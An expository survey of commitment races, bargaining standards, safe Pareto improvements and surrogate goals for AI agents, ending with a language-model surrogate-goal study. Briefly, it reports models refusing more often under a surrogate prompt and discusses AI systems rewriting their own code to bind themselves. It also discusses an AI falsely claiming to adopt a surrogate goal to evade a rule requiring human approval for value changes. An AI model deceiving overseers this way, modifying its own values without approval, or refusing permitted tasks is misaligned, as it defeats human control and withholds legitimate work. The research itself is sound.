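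Most modern AI systems are large collections of numbers that training adjusts gradually, rather than short programs. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) adapts the program game to agents of this kind. In the simplest case, each player sets one number, θ. A player's probability of cooperating rises with her own θ plus γ times the other player's θ. The coupling γ measures how strongly each player responds to the other's setting, and a γ of zero represents players who cannot see each other's settings.

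Each player then repeatedly adjusts her own θ in whatever direction increases her own payoff. Let *R* be the payoff for mutual cooperation, *T* for cheating a cooperator, *S* for being cheated and *P* for mutual defection. If both players start out about equally likely to cooperate or defect, they move towards cooperation when γ is above

γ* = (*T* + *P* − *R* − *S*) / (*R* + *T* − *P* − *S*).

With the payoffs used earlier, this is 2/6, or one third. Around the starting point, a small increase in a player's own chance of cooperating lowers her payoff by 1 point per unit, while the same increase in the other player's chance raises it by 3. Raising her θ therefore increases her payoff if the other player's chance of cooperating rises by more than a third as much as her own. In simulations of four standard games, the switch from defection to cooperation occurred close to where the formula predicts.

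The formula describes only the direction in which the players first move. Todorov and colleagues checked separately whether the point the players reach is an equilibrium, and with weak coupling it sometimes isn't. The coupling is also built into the model from the start, whereas an owner in a program game decides how her program will respond to others.

Todorov and colleagues tested this last point with small neural networks that could learn how strongly to respond to each other. Networks that began by responding strongly enough learned to cooperate, but those that began with no response to each other didn't reliably discover this behaviour, even though they were capable of it. Selfish training can preserve a conditional commitment that is already built in, but these experiments give little reason to expect it to produce one unaided.

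## Races to commit first

In a program game, both owners submit their programs at the same moment. If one of them could submit first and let the other read her program, she could use it to demand $9 whatever he submits, and he would do best to demand $1. He would like to go first for the same reason. Outside such games, often nobody fixes the order, so each side may hurry to bind itself before it learns what the other has done. Both can then end up bound to demands that together exceed what there is to share.

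### When both bargainers try to bind themselves

Schelling believed that rational bargainers could reach deadlock in this way. As Dutta (2010) notes, Schelling's arguments were informal, and the question has a definite answer only in a model that specifies when an attempt to commit succeeds. The economist Vincent Crawford built such a model in 1982, in which two bargainers announce demands simultaneously. If the demands are incompatible, each then decides whether to stand firm or back down. Backing down carries a penalty, and each bargainer learns only his own penalty, after making his demand.

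*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) reports Crawford's finding that the bargainers can fail to agree, and that every equilibrium carries some risk of this when commitments are usually easy to withdraw. The likely reason is that a bold demand is then fairly safe. Someone who makes one can usually withdraw it, and if she can't, her opponent can usually withdraw his. So both make bold demands, and occasionally neither can back down.

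This risk disappears in some models with less uncertainty. Abhinay Muthoo assumed that both sides know how much each would lose by backing down, and that larger concessions bring larger losses. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reviews this work and reports that bargainers in such models reach a deal without waste. Commitment typically affects only how they divide the money.

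According to *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen (2008) reached the bleaker conclusion that both sides may be unable to avoid aggressive, incompatible demands if they can try to commit only before they negotiate and their attempts sometimes fail.

A simple version shows why. Two players divide $10, and each can pay a tiny fee to try to bind herself to a demand. Each attempt works with probability *q*. If neither player is bound, they split the money evenly. If only one is bound, she gets her demand and the other gets the rest. If both are bound to demands that total more than $10, they get nothing.

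1. A player gains nothing by binding herself to $5 or less. If he is bound, she can get whatever his demand leaves by waiting, and if he isn't, she can get $5 by waiting.
2. In any compatible pair of demands, at least one is $5 or less, so that player would rather save the fee and wait.
3. If one player waits, the other does best to demand the whole $10.
4. A player who expects a demand for $10 should try to demand $10 too. If his attempt succeeds, she gets nothing whatever she does. If it fails, being bound to $10 is better for her than an even split.

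So both players try to bind themselves to demanding everything, and both succeed with probability *q*². If *q* is 0.9, they both get nothing 81 percent of the time and average $0.95 each, before the fee. If just one player held back, that player would average $0.50.

The fourth step depends on the chance of failure. If attempts always succeeded, a player who expected a demand for $10 would have no reason to pay the fee, and one side could take everything unopposed. The outcome also depends on how long commitments last. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen 2014), commitments wear off at random times. The negotiators first commit to incompatible offers, then wait until one of them is free to give way. The faster commitments wear off, the more equal the final terms are.

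### Why an agent might commit before it knows enough

The players in these models don't choose how much to learn about each other before they commit. Daniel Kokotajlo considered agents that do in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He was concerned with agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions. Such an agent doesn't care how its options came about, so if a threat leaves it with two bad options, it takes the less bad one, even if giving in rewards the threatener. Kokotajlo calls these agents both "bullies" and "cowards". His argument runs roughly as follows:

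1. An agent of this kind yields to a commitment it has learned of, if yielding costs less than a fight.
2. So each agent gains if others learn of its commitment before they have bound themselves.
3. An agent that keeps studying the others risks learning that one of them has already committed.
4. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit early, while it knows little about the others or about bargaining.
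5. Agents that commit in ignorance of one another may choose incompatible commitments, and then none of them can back down.

An agent also has a reason to wait, because it would choose a better commitment after more thought. Kokotajlo expects it to weigh the two reasons but still commit much sooner than would otherwise be best. As a group, the agents would do better if they all waited, but each does better by committing a little earlier than the rest.

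The first premise holds only when reputation matters little or the stakes are very high. As Kokotajlo says, even a selfish child won't hand over his lunch money if that would invite more bullying. The evidence from people is mixed. Chlaß and Miettinen describe a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which people who proposed a division conceded more to responders whose commitments were credible. But the responders chose much the same commitments whether or not they already knew the proposer's, so they didn't behave like agents that yield to any commitment they learn about.

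The incentive to hurry also weakens if many opponents won't yield, since demanding $9 early beats a safe $5 on average only if more than five in nine opponents yield.

Threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people, but Kokotajlo gives several reasons why advanced AI systems might be different. A program could bind itself by changing its own code, and others might find its commitments easier to believe. Some systems might be hard to retaliate against, or might not expect to meet others who would exploit a reputation for weakness. These are reasons to take the possibility seriously, but Kokotajlo offers no formal model and reports no race between actual AI systems. He describes his claims as "weakly held" and isn't certain the problem is big. He also recalls deciding to be updateless from then on when he first learned of the idea, and says he is now glad he had no way to bind himself.

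### Being first in logical time

Winning a race to commit first depends on whether the other agent has already taken the commitment into account, by seeing it or by working it out. Committing earlier by the clock doesn't decide the race, because the order that matters is logical time, the order in which agents' choices depend on reasoning about one another. This can differ from clock order.

Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), describe a game of Chicken in which the two orders differ. A predictor makes his choice at noon, and Alice sees it and makes hers a minute later. He moves first in time, so by ordinary backward induction he goes straight and she swerves. But this predictor foresees perfectly how Alice would respond to each of his choices, and he chooses the best reply to her whole policy.

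- If her policy is to swerve when he goes straight, he goes straight.
- If her policy is to go straight whatever he does, he swerves.

Her policy therefore comes first in logical time, even though she doesn't act until after noon. Slepnev's human has the same advantage over the program that simulates him.

When both agents can predict, there may be no fact about who commits first. If each driver assumes that the other has foreseen her decision and will adjust to it, both go straight and crash. A driver can't avoid being second just by refusing to run simulations, because even a rough guess about the other driver's incentives may tell her that he will probably go straight, which gives her a reason to swerve. To be sure of coming first, she has to commit before she has thought much about him.

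### Two fair standards that add up to too much

Agents might avoid a disaster if each committed to a fair share instead of trying to get everything. People often do this. In Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment, one player proposed how to divide €12 and the other accepted or refused. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. When only the responder could commit to a minimum beforehand, a selfish responder should have insisted on €10, but responders mostly committed to about half. When both could commit, proposers also committed to about half, although in theory they had nothing to gain by committing. In later rounds, these players lost almost no money to disagreement, whereas players who couldn't commit kept losing some.

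Dividing money evenly was an obvious standard in this experiment, and the players had many rounds to find out that others were using it. Agents that commit before they meet may not share a standard. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think for a while about game theory and then alter themselves to resist bullies and punish them heavily. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. They meet many years later and can't avoid an all-out war.

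These standards can clash. For example, two players can share up to $10, but the second can receive at most $5. If they don't agree, both get nothing.

The Nash solution is the division with the largest product of the two players' gains. Here that is $5 each, since 5 × 5 is 25, while a division of $6 and $4 gives 24. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of the most that player could get. The first player could get $10 and the second $5, so the first gets twice as much as the second, or about $6.67 and $3.33.

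Both standards are reasonable. Without the $5 limit, both would give an even split. The limit leaves the Nash solution unchanged because it rules out only divisions that weren't the solution anyway. It matters under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution because it halves the most that the second player could get.

If each player commits to the standard that favours him or her, the first demands $6.67 and the second demands $5. The demands total $11.67, which is $1.67 more than the $10 available, so both players get nothing.

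Commitment might push bargainers towards one standard. In Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, a player's demand helps determine how much that player would lose by backing down. Bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately. When conceding means an extremely large loss, the model predicts a single division, the one Ehud Kalai proposed, in which the two sides' gains keep a fixed ratio. But agents that rush to commit before learning about each other lack that familiarity, and the model also has equilibria in which agreement is delayed.

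### Agreeing on how to bargain

A common answer to the problem is to commit to a fair demand and refuse unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. DiGiovanni objects in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) that this works only if the other side either uses the same standard of fairness or chooses its demand with the refusals in mind. An agent that commits to a fair demand keeps its policy independent of the other side's to avoid being exploited, and the other side may do the same for the same reason.

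In the example with the $5 limit, suppose the first player demands $6.67, and the second player's rule is to accept his $3.33 slightly less than three quarters of the time. She then averages just under $5, so she would have done better to ask for $5. But if she settled on her standard without considering his rule, the rule doesn't deter her, and both players get nothing about a quarter of the time.

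DiGiovanni also doubts that capable agents will all come to bargain the same way. The best way to bargain depends on the opponent, so agents that have met, or expect to meet, different opponents may learn different methods.

Agents could commit early to a procedure for settling such differences instead of to a particular share. DiGiovanni discusses one that Yudkowsky suggested. Each player starts with the division she considers fair, then lists further divisions she would also accept. In each of these, both players get less than before, but the other player loses less than she does. The players continue until their lists meet. The table applies this procedure to the clash between $6.67 and $5.

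| For each dollar a player gives up, the other loses | First player gets | Second player gets | Wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | $5.00 | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| 10 cents | $4.81 | $3.15 | $2.04 |
| 50 cents | $3.33 | $1.67 | $5.00 |

The waste discourages players from exaggerating what they think is fair. With a loss of 10 cents, a first player who started by asking for $7.67 would end up with $4.70 instead of $4.81. Without the loss, exaggerating would cost her nothing.

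DiGiovanni objects that an agent may do better by staying out of the procedure. He imagines two AI systems: Friendly, which shares human values, and Clippy, which doesn't. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down if they have no procedure, and it wouldn't mind a fight very much. Clippy doesn't join, because if it did, Friendly would no longer have to fear the worst kind of conflict and might demand more.

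Friendly could promise not to raise its demand if Clippy joins. To trust this promise, Clippy would have to check what Friendly would have demanded otherwise, which is harder than checking what Friendly actually does. A more basic difficulty is that agents who have to choose a procedure before they learn about one another may choose different procedures, which creates the same problem as having different standards of fairness.

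### Whether being updateless removes the problem

An updateless agent may seem to have no need to rush to commit. It can wait until it has to bargain, then do what it would have wanted to commit to earlier, ignoring anything it has since learned that would weaken its position. DiGiovanni thinks this could prevent some foolish commitments, assuming the agent can act this way and others can tell.

But updatelessness doesn't help two agents that each ignore the other's demand, because they are back in a game in which both choose at once. In the version of Chicken in which a crash is worth −20, a driver does better to go straight if she thinks there is less than a 1 in 23 chance that the other will. If two updateless drivers both start out with this belief, they crash every time, even though each follows the best policy according to her early beliefs.

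Learning about an opponent helps a driver avoid a crash but can also weaken her bargaining position. She can't avoid this tradeoff by learning everything first and then deciding what to use. If that decision depends on what she has learned about the other driver, he can still influence her through it, and if it doesn't, she is ignoring the information. Defenders of updateless theories reply that an updateless agent never needs to fear information, because it responds to each fact as its earlier self would have wanted. But the earlier self still had to decide, before learning the facts, which of them should influence the agent.

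Macé and colleagues address the related problem that an agent may commit before it has thought of some important possibility. In their game of Chicken, Alice gets 0 if she goes straight while the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves while he goes straight, and −10 in a crash. Instead of the ordinary predictor, Alice may face a "crazy" one who goes straight whatever her policy is. If she faces the crazy one with probability *c*, always going straight gets her −10*c* on average. Swerving whenever he goes straight gets her −1, because both predictors then go straight. So she should be willing to swerve if *c* is above one tenth.

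Now suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She adopts a policy of always going straight and expects the predictor to swerve, but sees him go straight. A closed-minded Alice keeps to her policy, while an open-minded one asks what probability she should have given to crazy predictors at the start and follows the policy that would have been best given that probability. If her answer is 20 percent, always going straight would have averaged −2, so she swerves and gets −1.

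If she had answered 5 percent, she would have kept going straight. Macé and colleagues treat her answer as an input to their theory and leave open how she should choose it.

An ordinary predictor can exploit an open-minded Alice. If he foresees that going straight will make her think of crazy predictors and swerve, he goes straight. Alice could refuse to revise her policy whenever revising it would reward such a move, but then she would also crash into a predictor who really was crazy. Macé and colleagues conclude that an agent can't always both follow the policy that is best according to its revised beliefs and be safe from this kind of exploitation, and they would rather it follow the best policy.

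Open-mindedness could prevent the clash between the two fairness standards if one player had never heard of the other's. DiGiovanni accepts this but points out that a player would still have an incentive to keep her demand independent of her opponent's. An opponent could also exploit open-mindedness by inventing a standard that suited him. Work on the approach has continued, including a defence by Abram Demski in 2024. The overview page *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes the approach's aim as allowing some changes in probabilities "without fully updating on evidence".

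Another proposal is to design agents that no information can harm. Such an agent would first try to agree on a joint plan, like tossing a coin to decide which driver swerves. If it learned that the other driver had already committed to going straight, it would sometimes go straight too, just often enough to leave him worse off than if he had accepted the coin toss.

With a crash at −20, the coin toss gives each driver 3 on average. If he is bound to going straight and she goes straight with probability *x*, he averages 4 − 24*x*. This is below 3 if *x* is above 1/24, so a small risk of a crash removes his advantage over the coin toss. At *x* = 1/24, her own average also falls, from 2 to about 1.08. If he bound himself without considering how she would respond, she takes this loss without having deterred him.

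The agent must also decide what joint plan is fair. If two agents of this kind had to share $10 with the $5 limit, the second could try to hold the first to $5, while the first tried to hold the second to $3.33. They would waste at least $1.67 of the $10, which is much better than losing all of it. But each agent would have to adopt its rule before learning whom it would meet, so its design would still depend on its early guesses about others.

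### Whether there is any need to hurry

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025) argues that artificial superintelligences (ASIs), meaning AIs far more capable than people, are under little time pressure when they bargain at a distance by simulating one another. On this account, an ASI should commit before it simulates the other and reads the other's commitment, and before its own reasoning becomes too long for the other to simulate. Neither deadline is close, so it can take its time and choose a moderate demand. If the other does the same, their demands should be roughly compatible.

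The post includes a rule to limit the damage if the agents' demands overlap slightly. Suppose each agent commits to taking 51 percent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 percent, then destroys another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Each ends up with 47 percent, so together they lose only 6 percent of the pie. The second penalty is meant to discourage bluffing. Without it, an agent could demand 70 percent in the hope of meeting a timid opponent and be no worse off if it met a firm one.

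Larger disagreements do much more damage. If both agents demand 60 percent, the same rule leaves them with 20 percent each, and if both demand two thirds, they get nothing. In the clash between demands of $6.67 and $5, the rule leaves them with $3.33 and $1.67. The author expects superintelligent agents to understand each other's biases well enough to avoid large overlaps, but gives no proof of this.

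The author soon became less confident. On 13 April they wrote in the post that the solution had only a 75 percent chance of working, because an agent still deciding what to commit to might accidentally imagine the other too accurately. On 16 April they reported a "potentially fatal flaw".

The flaw concerns agents that refuse to reward anyone who commits to an extreme demand. Such an agent could make an exception for another agent that committed to demanding $9 without knowing about the exception. Accepting the remaining $1 is better than getting nothing, and it seems not to encourage extreme demands, because the other agent wasn't counting on the exception. But then agents that commit in ignorance do well, and the race to commit first may return.

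A commenter had already argued that refusing an extreme demand could discourage agents from making it. If many agents made themselves immovable and hid how they had done it, others would learn to distrust immovable opponents in general. The post's author thought this might better explain why races end fairly, but was no longer sure that they do. The post now claims only that its rule can prevent a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

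DiGiovanni also thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall. Fair demands are less risky than greedy ones because more agents will accept them, so he doesn't expect greedy demands to be the norm. But he thinks people are too quick to conclude that, because fighting is bad for everyone involved, intelligent agents won't fight. An agent that correctly believes nine opponents in ten will yield to a demand for $9 averages $8.10 by making it, even though one meeting in ten ends in a fight.

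He doesn't think greater ability will necessarily solve this. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players want mutual cooperation, and better technology for making conditional commitments can help them achieve it. In Chicken, the players want different outcomes, so an agent that becomes better at bargaining may still face an opponent that has improved just as much.

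## Making threats less harmful when they cannot be ruled out

Agents that are good at bargaining may still end up bound to incompatible demands. If they can't rule out a fight, they can try to make it less destructive, for instance by giving a threatener something harmless to attack.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann gave them that name in 2017. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, so Bob could extort money by threatening to kill her. Alice changes her values so that she also cares strongly about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead, and if Alice refuses to pay and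 he makes it, she is still alive.

People can't easily acquire such a goal, but the designers of an AI system might be able to give it one. Suppose a threatener demands 4 from a target. If he carries out his threat, she loses 10 and he loses 1, and he is committed to doing so if she refuses. She refuses one time in five, perhaps because she sometimes thinks he is bluffing.

| Threat aimed at | She gives in (80%) | She refuses (20%) | Her average loss | His average gain |
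|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What she values** | loses 4 | loses 10 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| **The surrogate** | loses 4 | loses 0 | 3.2 | 3.0 |

These losses cover only what she valued before she adopted the surrogate. The threatener gains 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 3.0 on average in both cases, as long as he also loses 1 by attacking the surrogate and she gives in just as often.

She still loses 3.2 on average by paying. A policy of refusing all threats could prevent that loss too, but only if it deters the threatener. Baumann suggests adopting a surrogate goal before trying such measures, so that anyone who punishes her for using them will attack the surrogate.

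### Improving on a conflict without predicting it

A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is often hard to tell whether an agreement is one. In Chicken, tossing a coin to decide who swerves is better for both drivers than crashing. But a driver who expects the other to swerve anyway would reject the coin toss, because she expects a payoff of 4 without it and an average of 3 with it. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) points out that each driver may expect the other to swerve, or pretend to expect it.

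Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, found a way around this problem. In their example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each parliament leaves the decision to a commission. If both countries have raised armies, the payoffs are:

| | He demands the desert | He refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **She demands the desert** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
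| **She refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If neither country has an army, the payoffs are the same except that clashing demands give each country 1 instead of leading to war. But a country without an army gets −5 if the other has one, so by default both raise armies.

The parliaments can instead tell their commissions not to raise an army, and to treat a clash of demands as if its payoff were still −3. Each parliament's instructions apply only if the other parliament gives the same ones. The commissions then work with the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. If they would have gone to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3; otherwise its payoff is unchanged. If the probability of war was *w*, each country gains 4*w* on average. The parliaments don't need to know *w*, or which country would have backed down.

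To state this exactly, let Γ be the original game and Π(Γ) the outcome when the representatives play it. Let Γˢ be a new game in which they choose from some of the original actions and may pursue different payoffs. The function *u* gives the original players' own payoffs. Then Γˢ is a *safe Pareto improvement* (SPI) on Γ if, for every player,

*u*(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ *u*(Π(Γ)) with certainty.

It is a strict SPI if some player also has a positive probability of doing better.

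Oesterheld and Conitzer derive such improvements from two assumptions. The first is that representatives never choose an action if another would be better whatever the other representatives do. The second is that they play games with the same structure in the same way, even if the actions have different names. The second assumption is more doubtful, because a commission that knew no soldiers would die might make bolder demands even if its own rewards were unchanged.

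The players may also want to improve a game they are playing themselves, without giving representatives different goals. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's approach, the players first commit to carrying out whatever a substitute game with tokens determines, and then play that game. To keep the structure of the original game, each player's new payoff must be her old payoff multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant.

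This rule limits what the drivers can do in ordinary Chicken. The two outcomes in which one driver swerves are already efficient, meaning neither driver can gain unless the other loses. A safe improvement must leave both outcomes as they are, and the only rule of this form that does so leaves every payoff unchanged. The drivers therefore can't make the crash less harmful this way.

Two drivers in a game of chicken can make threats less harmful if one of them has another option that creates more total value. Suppose a crash gives each driver −9, both swerving gives each 3, and one swerving alone gives 1 to the driver who swerves and 5 to the other. The first driver can also concede, which gives him 0 and the second driver 8. He would never do this by default, because swerving is always better for him. But suppose the drivers agree to treat their original choices as tokens, and to decide what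 to do based on those tokens. If his token is "swerve" and hers is "straight", he can concede and she can pay him 3, leaving him with 3 and her with 5. Similar agreements for the other pairs of tokens can halve the distance between every payoff and 5. Each driver then gets 4 instead of 3 when both tokens are "swerve". When both are "straight", they toss a weighted coin so that they crash only five times in twelve and otherwise both swerve, which gives each an average of −2 instead of −9.

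### Getting the threatener to aim at the surrogate

A surrogate goal works only if the threatener believes the target has it. If Bob thinks Alice's concern about the sphere is a trick, he will threaten her life as before. After adopting the goal, she has a reason to hide it from anyone who hasn't yet threatened her. Baumann therefore thinks she should announce the change before making it. Developers could avoid the problem by giving an AI system the surrogate goal from the start and letting others verify it.

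Even a threatener who believes her may have no reason to prefer the surrogate, since both threats give him an expected payoff of 3.0 in the example. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni suggests slightly reducing what the threatener loses by carrying out the surrogate threat. If he loses 0.9 instead of 1 and she still gives in 80 percent of the time, his expected payoff rises to 3.02. She could instead give in less often to threats against what she really values, but that could hurt her if he ignored the surrogate.

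It is hard for a target to choose how often to give in to threats against her surrogate goal when the threatener knows things about himself that she doesn't. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a threatener who alone knows how much he would lose by carrying out each threat, for instance in reputation. If he would lose 2 by attacking the surrogate, he gains only 2.8 by threatening it, which is less than he gains by threatening her real interests. She could make him prefer the surrogate by giving in to surrogate threats 85 percent of the time, which raises his gain to 3.1. But a threatener who would lose only 1 by attacking it would then gain 3.25, and more people might find it worthwhile to threaten her.

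A surrogate that makes threats less profitable carries a different risk. People who make a living from threats might punish her for adopting it, and to deter her they would have to attack what she already values. Baumann therefore wants the surrogate to leave threats as attractive as they were before. A surrogate offers no protection against someone who simply wants her dead.

The surrogate must also be separate from her other interests. "Preventing murder" would be a poor choice, since Bob could target both that goal and Alice's life with a single threat. He might also threaten both her life and the sphere to put more pressure on her. Baumann suggests that she mind larger spheres more, so that Bob can increase the pressure by threatening to make a bigger one instead.

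Platinum spheres of that size are rare, so Alice won't normally spend money preventing them. She could also care about them only when someone makes them as a threat, but then she would have to distinguish threats from ordinary trade, and that distinction depends on what would have happened otherwise.

Other people complicate the choice of surrogate, because a threat to Alice's life also puts pressure on her relatives, who might help her pay. If they don't share her surrogate, Bob may prefer to threaten her life and get money from the whole family. But if they share it, a threat meant for one of them may harm them all.

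Once Alice really cares about the sphere, she has the same reason to protect it with a second surrogate. Baumann suggests that she could commit to not changing her values again. An updateless agent wouldn't have to change its values at all, since it could follow a policy of treating threats about the sphere as if they were serious.

### Bargaining as if the danger were still real

A surrogate goal can tempt the owner of an AI agent to have it bargain more aggressively, because she loses nothing when it refuses a surrogate threat. But if the agent refused half the time, the threatener would gain only 1.5 by threatening the surrogate, and he would go back to threatening the owner. Similarly, if the parliaments told their commissions to make bolder demands because war was no longer possible, neither parliament could count on doing as well as before.

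DiGiovanni describes two conditions that might rule this out. Under *participation independence*, an agent makes the same demand as it would if its counterpart hadn't adopted the SPI. Under *foreknowledge independence*, it makes the same demand as it would if it had known beforehand that the counterpart wouldn't adopt the SPI. For example, an agent that expects the SPI to make a clash harmless might demand 60 percent of a pie, whether or not the counterpart actually adopts it. If the agent would have demanded 50 percent had it known the counterpart wouldn't adopt the SPI, it meets the first condition but not the second. A counterpart that doesn't adopt the SPI then faces a higher demand, and a clash over it would be harmful.

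Researchers haven't settled whether an agent needs to meet the second condition. If it does, the order of decisions matters. An agent that adopts a surrogate goal before deciding what to demand still cares about the threats it may provoke. If its owner sets the demands first, knowing that any damage will fall on a surrogate, she has less reason to avoid provoking threats.

DiGiovanni also discusses Oesterheld's objection that an SPI is guaranteed to improve only on a particular default. In the example, a surrogate reduces the target's average loss from 5.2 to 3.2. But if she could deter the threatener completely by visibly refusing to pay, she would lose nothing. A surrogate that is better than the default may therefore still not be her best policy.

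### When agents would choose to renegotiate

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, asked when agents that do form probabilities would choose an SPI for their own benefit. Their agents submit programs that can read each other's code. A *renegotiation program* contains an ordinary program as its default. When two renegotiation programs meet, they work out what their defaults would do. If the outcome would be wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they follow their defaults. For example, two countries about to fight over territory could instead accept a lottery with the same odds as the war.

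A player loses nothing by using a renegotiation program if she is certain that nobody will treat her worse for being willing to renegotiate. She gains if the other program proposes the same improvement, and otherwise gets the outcome her default would have produced.

But the players may propose different improvements, which brings back the original bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program accept a set of outcomes, which can depend on what the other program accepts. In their example, two people choose a time to meet. The first gets a payoff of 3 from slot 1 and 1 from slot 2, and the second gets the reverse. Each gets 1 from slot 3, and 0 if they don't meet.

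If each player insists on their preferred slot, they don't meet. The first player can safely accept slot 3 as a fallback because it gives the second player only 1, the same as he would have got by agreeing to slot 1, so he gains nothing by holding out for it. If he reasons the same way, they meet in slot 3.

More generally, a player can offer a fallback that gives the other side no more than the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. If both players do this, each gets at least her own minimum. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players who expect no punishment for adding these fallbacks never do worse by adding them. These players end up using them if they also prefer to accept more outcomes whenever doing so leaves them no worse off.

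The value of this guarantee depends on the game. In Chicken, it gives each driver at least 2, the payoff for swerving alone, even if they would lose 20 in a crash. In the demand game, it guarantees a player nothing, because giving one player $10 and the other $0 is also efficient. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that their method can't guarantee more in general, since players may still disagree about any further improvement.

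In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflicts between powerful AI systems, published DiGiovanni's research agenda. One open question is whether the 2024 results still hold when agents commit at different times. DiGiovanni reports that unpublished work suggests the core argument survives, but this work needs more checking.

The assumption that nobody punishes renegotiation may also fail. An opponent might check only whether an agent uses SPIs at all, and demand more if it does. One of the published programs offers its fallback too freely, so an opponent can bargain harder against it at little risk. DiGiovanni thinks this will be easy to fix but hasn't confirmed it formally. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes in another 2026 post that an agent might refuse to take part to look aggressive.

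These programs also have to verify what their opponents would have done against a different program, just as Clippy would have to before trusting Friendly's promise. A surrogate goal might avoid this problem if the owner delegates all bargaining to the agent, because others would only have to verify the agent's goals.

DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use SPIs by default but worries that early decisions could prevent this. For example, developers might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war then left the AI unable to reach any humans, it could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni proposes an exception for surrogate goals in that situation, though an AI that wanted to change its values for other reasons might falsely claim to be adopting a surrogate goal.

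### Conflicts caused by private information

Agents may also fight because one doesn't know how strong the other is. Suppose two countries dispute $10, and a war costs each of them $2. The first country is equally likely to be strong, with an 80 percent chance of winning a war, or weak, with a 20 percent chance. Only the first country knows which it is. War is worth $6 to it if it is strong and nothing if it is weak.

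The second country can offer $6, which the first will always accept, and keep $4. Or it can offer almost nothing, which the first will accept only if it is weak. With the low offer, the second country keeps nearly $10 half the time and expects to get nothing from a war the other half, so it averages almost $5. Since this is more than $4, it makes the low offer, and the two countries fight half the time.

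A strong country would like to prove its strength, but inspectors who counted its missiles would also learn where they were. If that reduced its chance of winning a war to 50 percent, war would be worth only $3 to it, and the other country could offer it $3 instead of $6. So the strong country keeps its strength secret, even though this can lead to war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study agents that can disclose information on the condition that others respond in a certain way. In this example, the first country's program would reveal the country's strength only if the second country's program was bound to make an agreed offer in response and not to exploit what it learned. The offer might be $7 if the first country is strong and $1 if it is weak. The first country then averages $4 instead of about $3, the second averages $6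 instead of about $5, and they never fight.

DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that, under certain conditions, commitments of this kind can lead to efficient outcomes, whatever the private information turns out to be. There may be many such agreements, as with program equilibria in general, and the agents still have to settle on one. Disclosure also can't help agents that already know everything relevant about each other but have bound themselves to incompatible demands.

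### Surrogate goals in language models

A surrogate goal is useful only if an AI agent responds to surrogate threats as it would to real ones. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models could do this. The surrogate goal was to prevent the threatener from burning their own money. The researchers used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to pay for a place in its directory. It threatens either to spend money spreading damaging rumours about him or to burn the same amount.

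They compared four methods:

- **Simple prompt:** the researchers explain surrogate goals to the model and tell it to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** they train the model further on examples of the intended responses.
- **Three steps:** one prompt asks the model whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat. If it does, a second asks the model to rewrite it as an ordinary threat. A third, which doesn't mention surrogate goals, asks for a response.
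- **Three steps with a trained translator:** the same, except that the researchers fine-tune the model that rewrites the threat.

The three-step methods also address the risk that a model will refuse threats more often when they are harmless. The third prompt presents only an ordinary threat, so the model answering it has no information that refusing is safe.

The researchers sampled 20 responses per scenario and compared how often a model gave in to surrogate threats with how often it had originally given in to ordinary ones. They also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons other than a threat, such as a bush fire, to see whether the surrogate goal affected unrelated decisions. In the table, "reasoning" means the model wrote out its thinking before answering.

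| Method | Match between the two kinds of threat | Change in behaviour without a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | closest | about 9 percentage points |
| Three steps | close second | at most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt with reasoning | much worse | slightly over 5 points |
| Simple prompt without reasoning | much worse | more than 10 points |

The simple prompt considerably changed how the models responded to ordinary threats, while fine-tuning and the three-step method caused no detectable change. It also lowered some models' scores on standard tests of ability. Claude 3 Opus did much worse, apparently because it refused to answer more often, but GPT-4 was unaffected. The other methods had little or no effect on these scores. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method because it had the fewest side effects.

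The models are now several generations old. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024, and it learned better from its own responses than from those of the more capable GPT-4. With the three-step method, GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the researchers had usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

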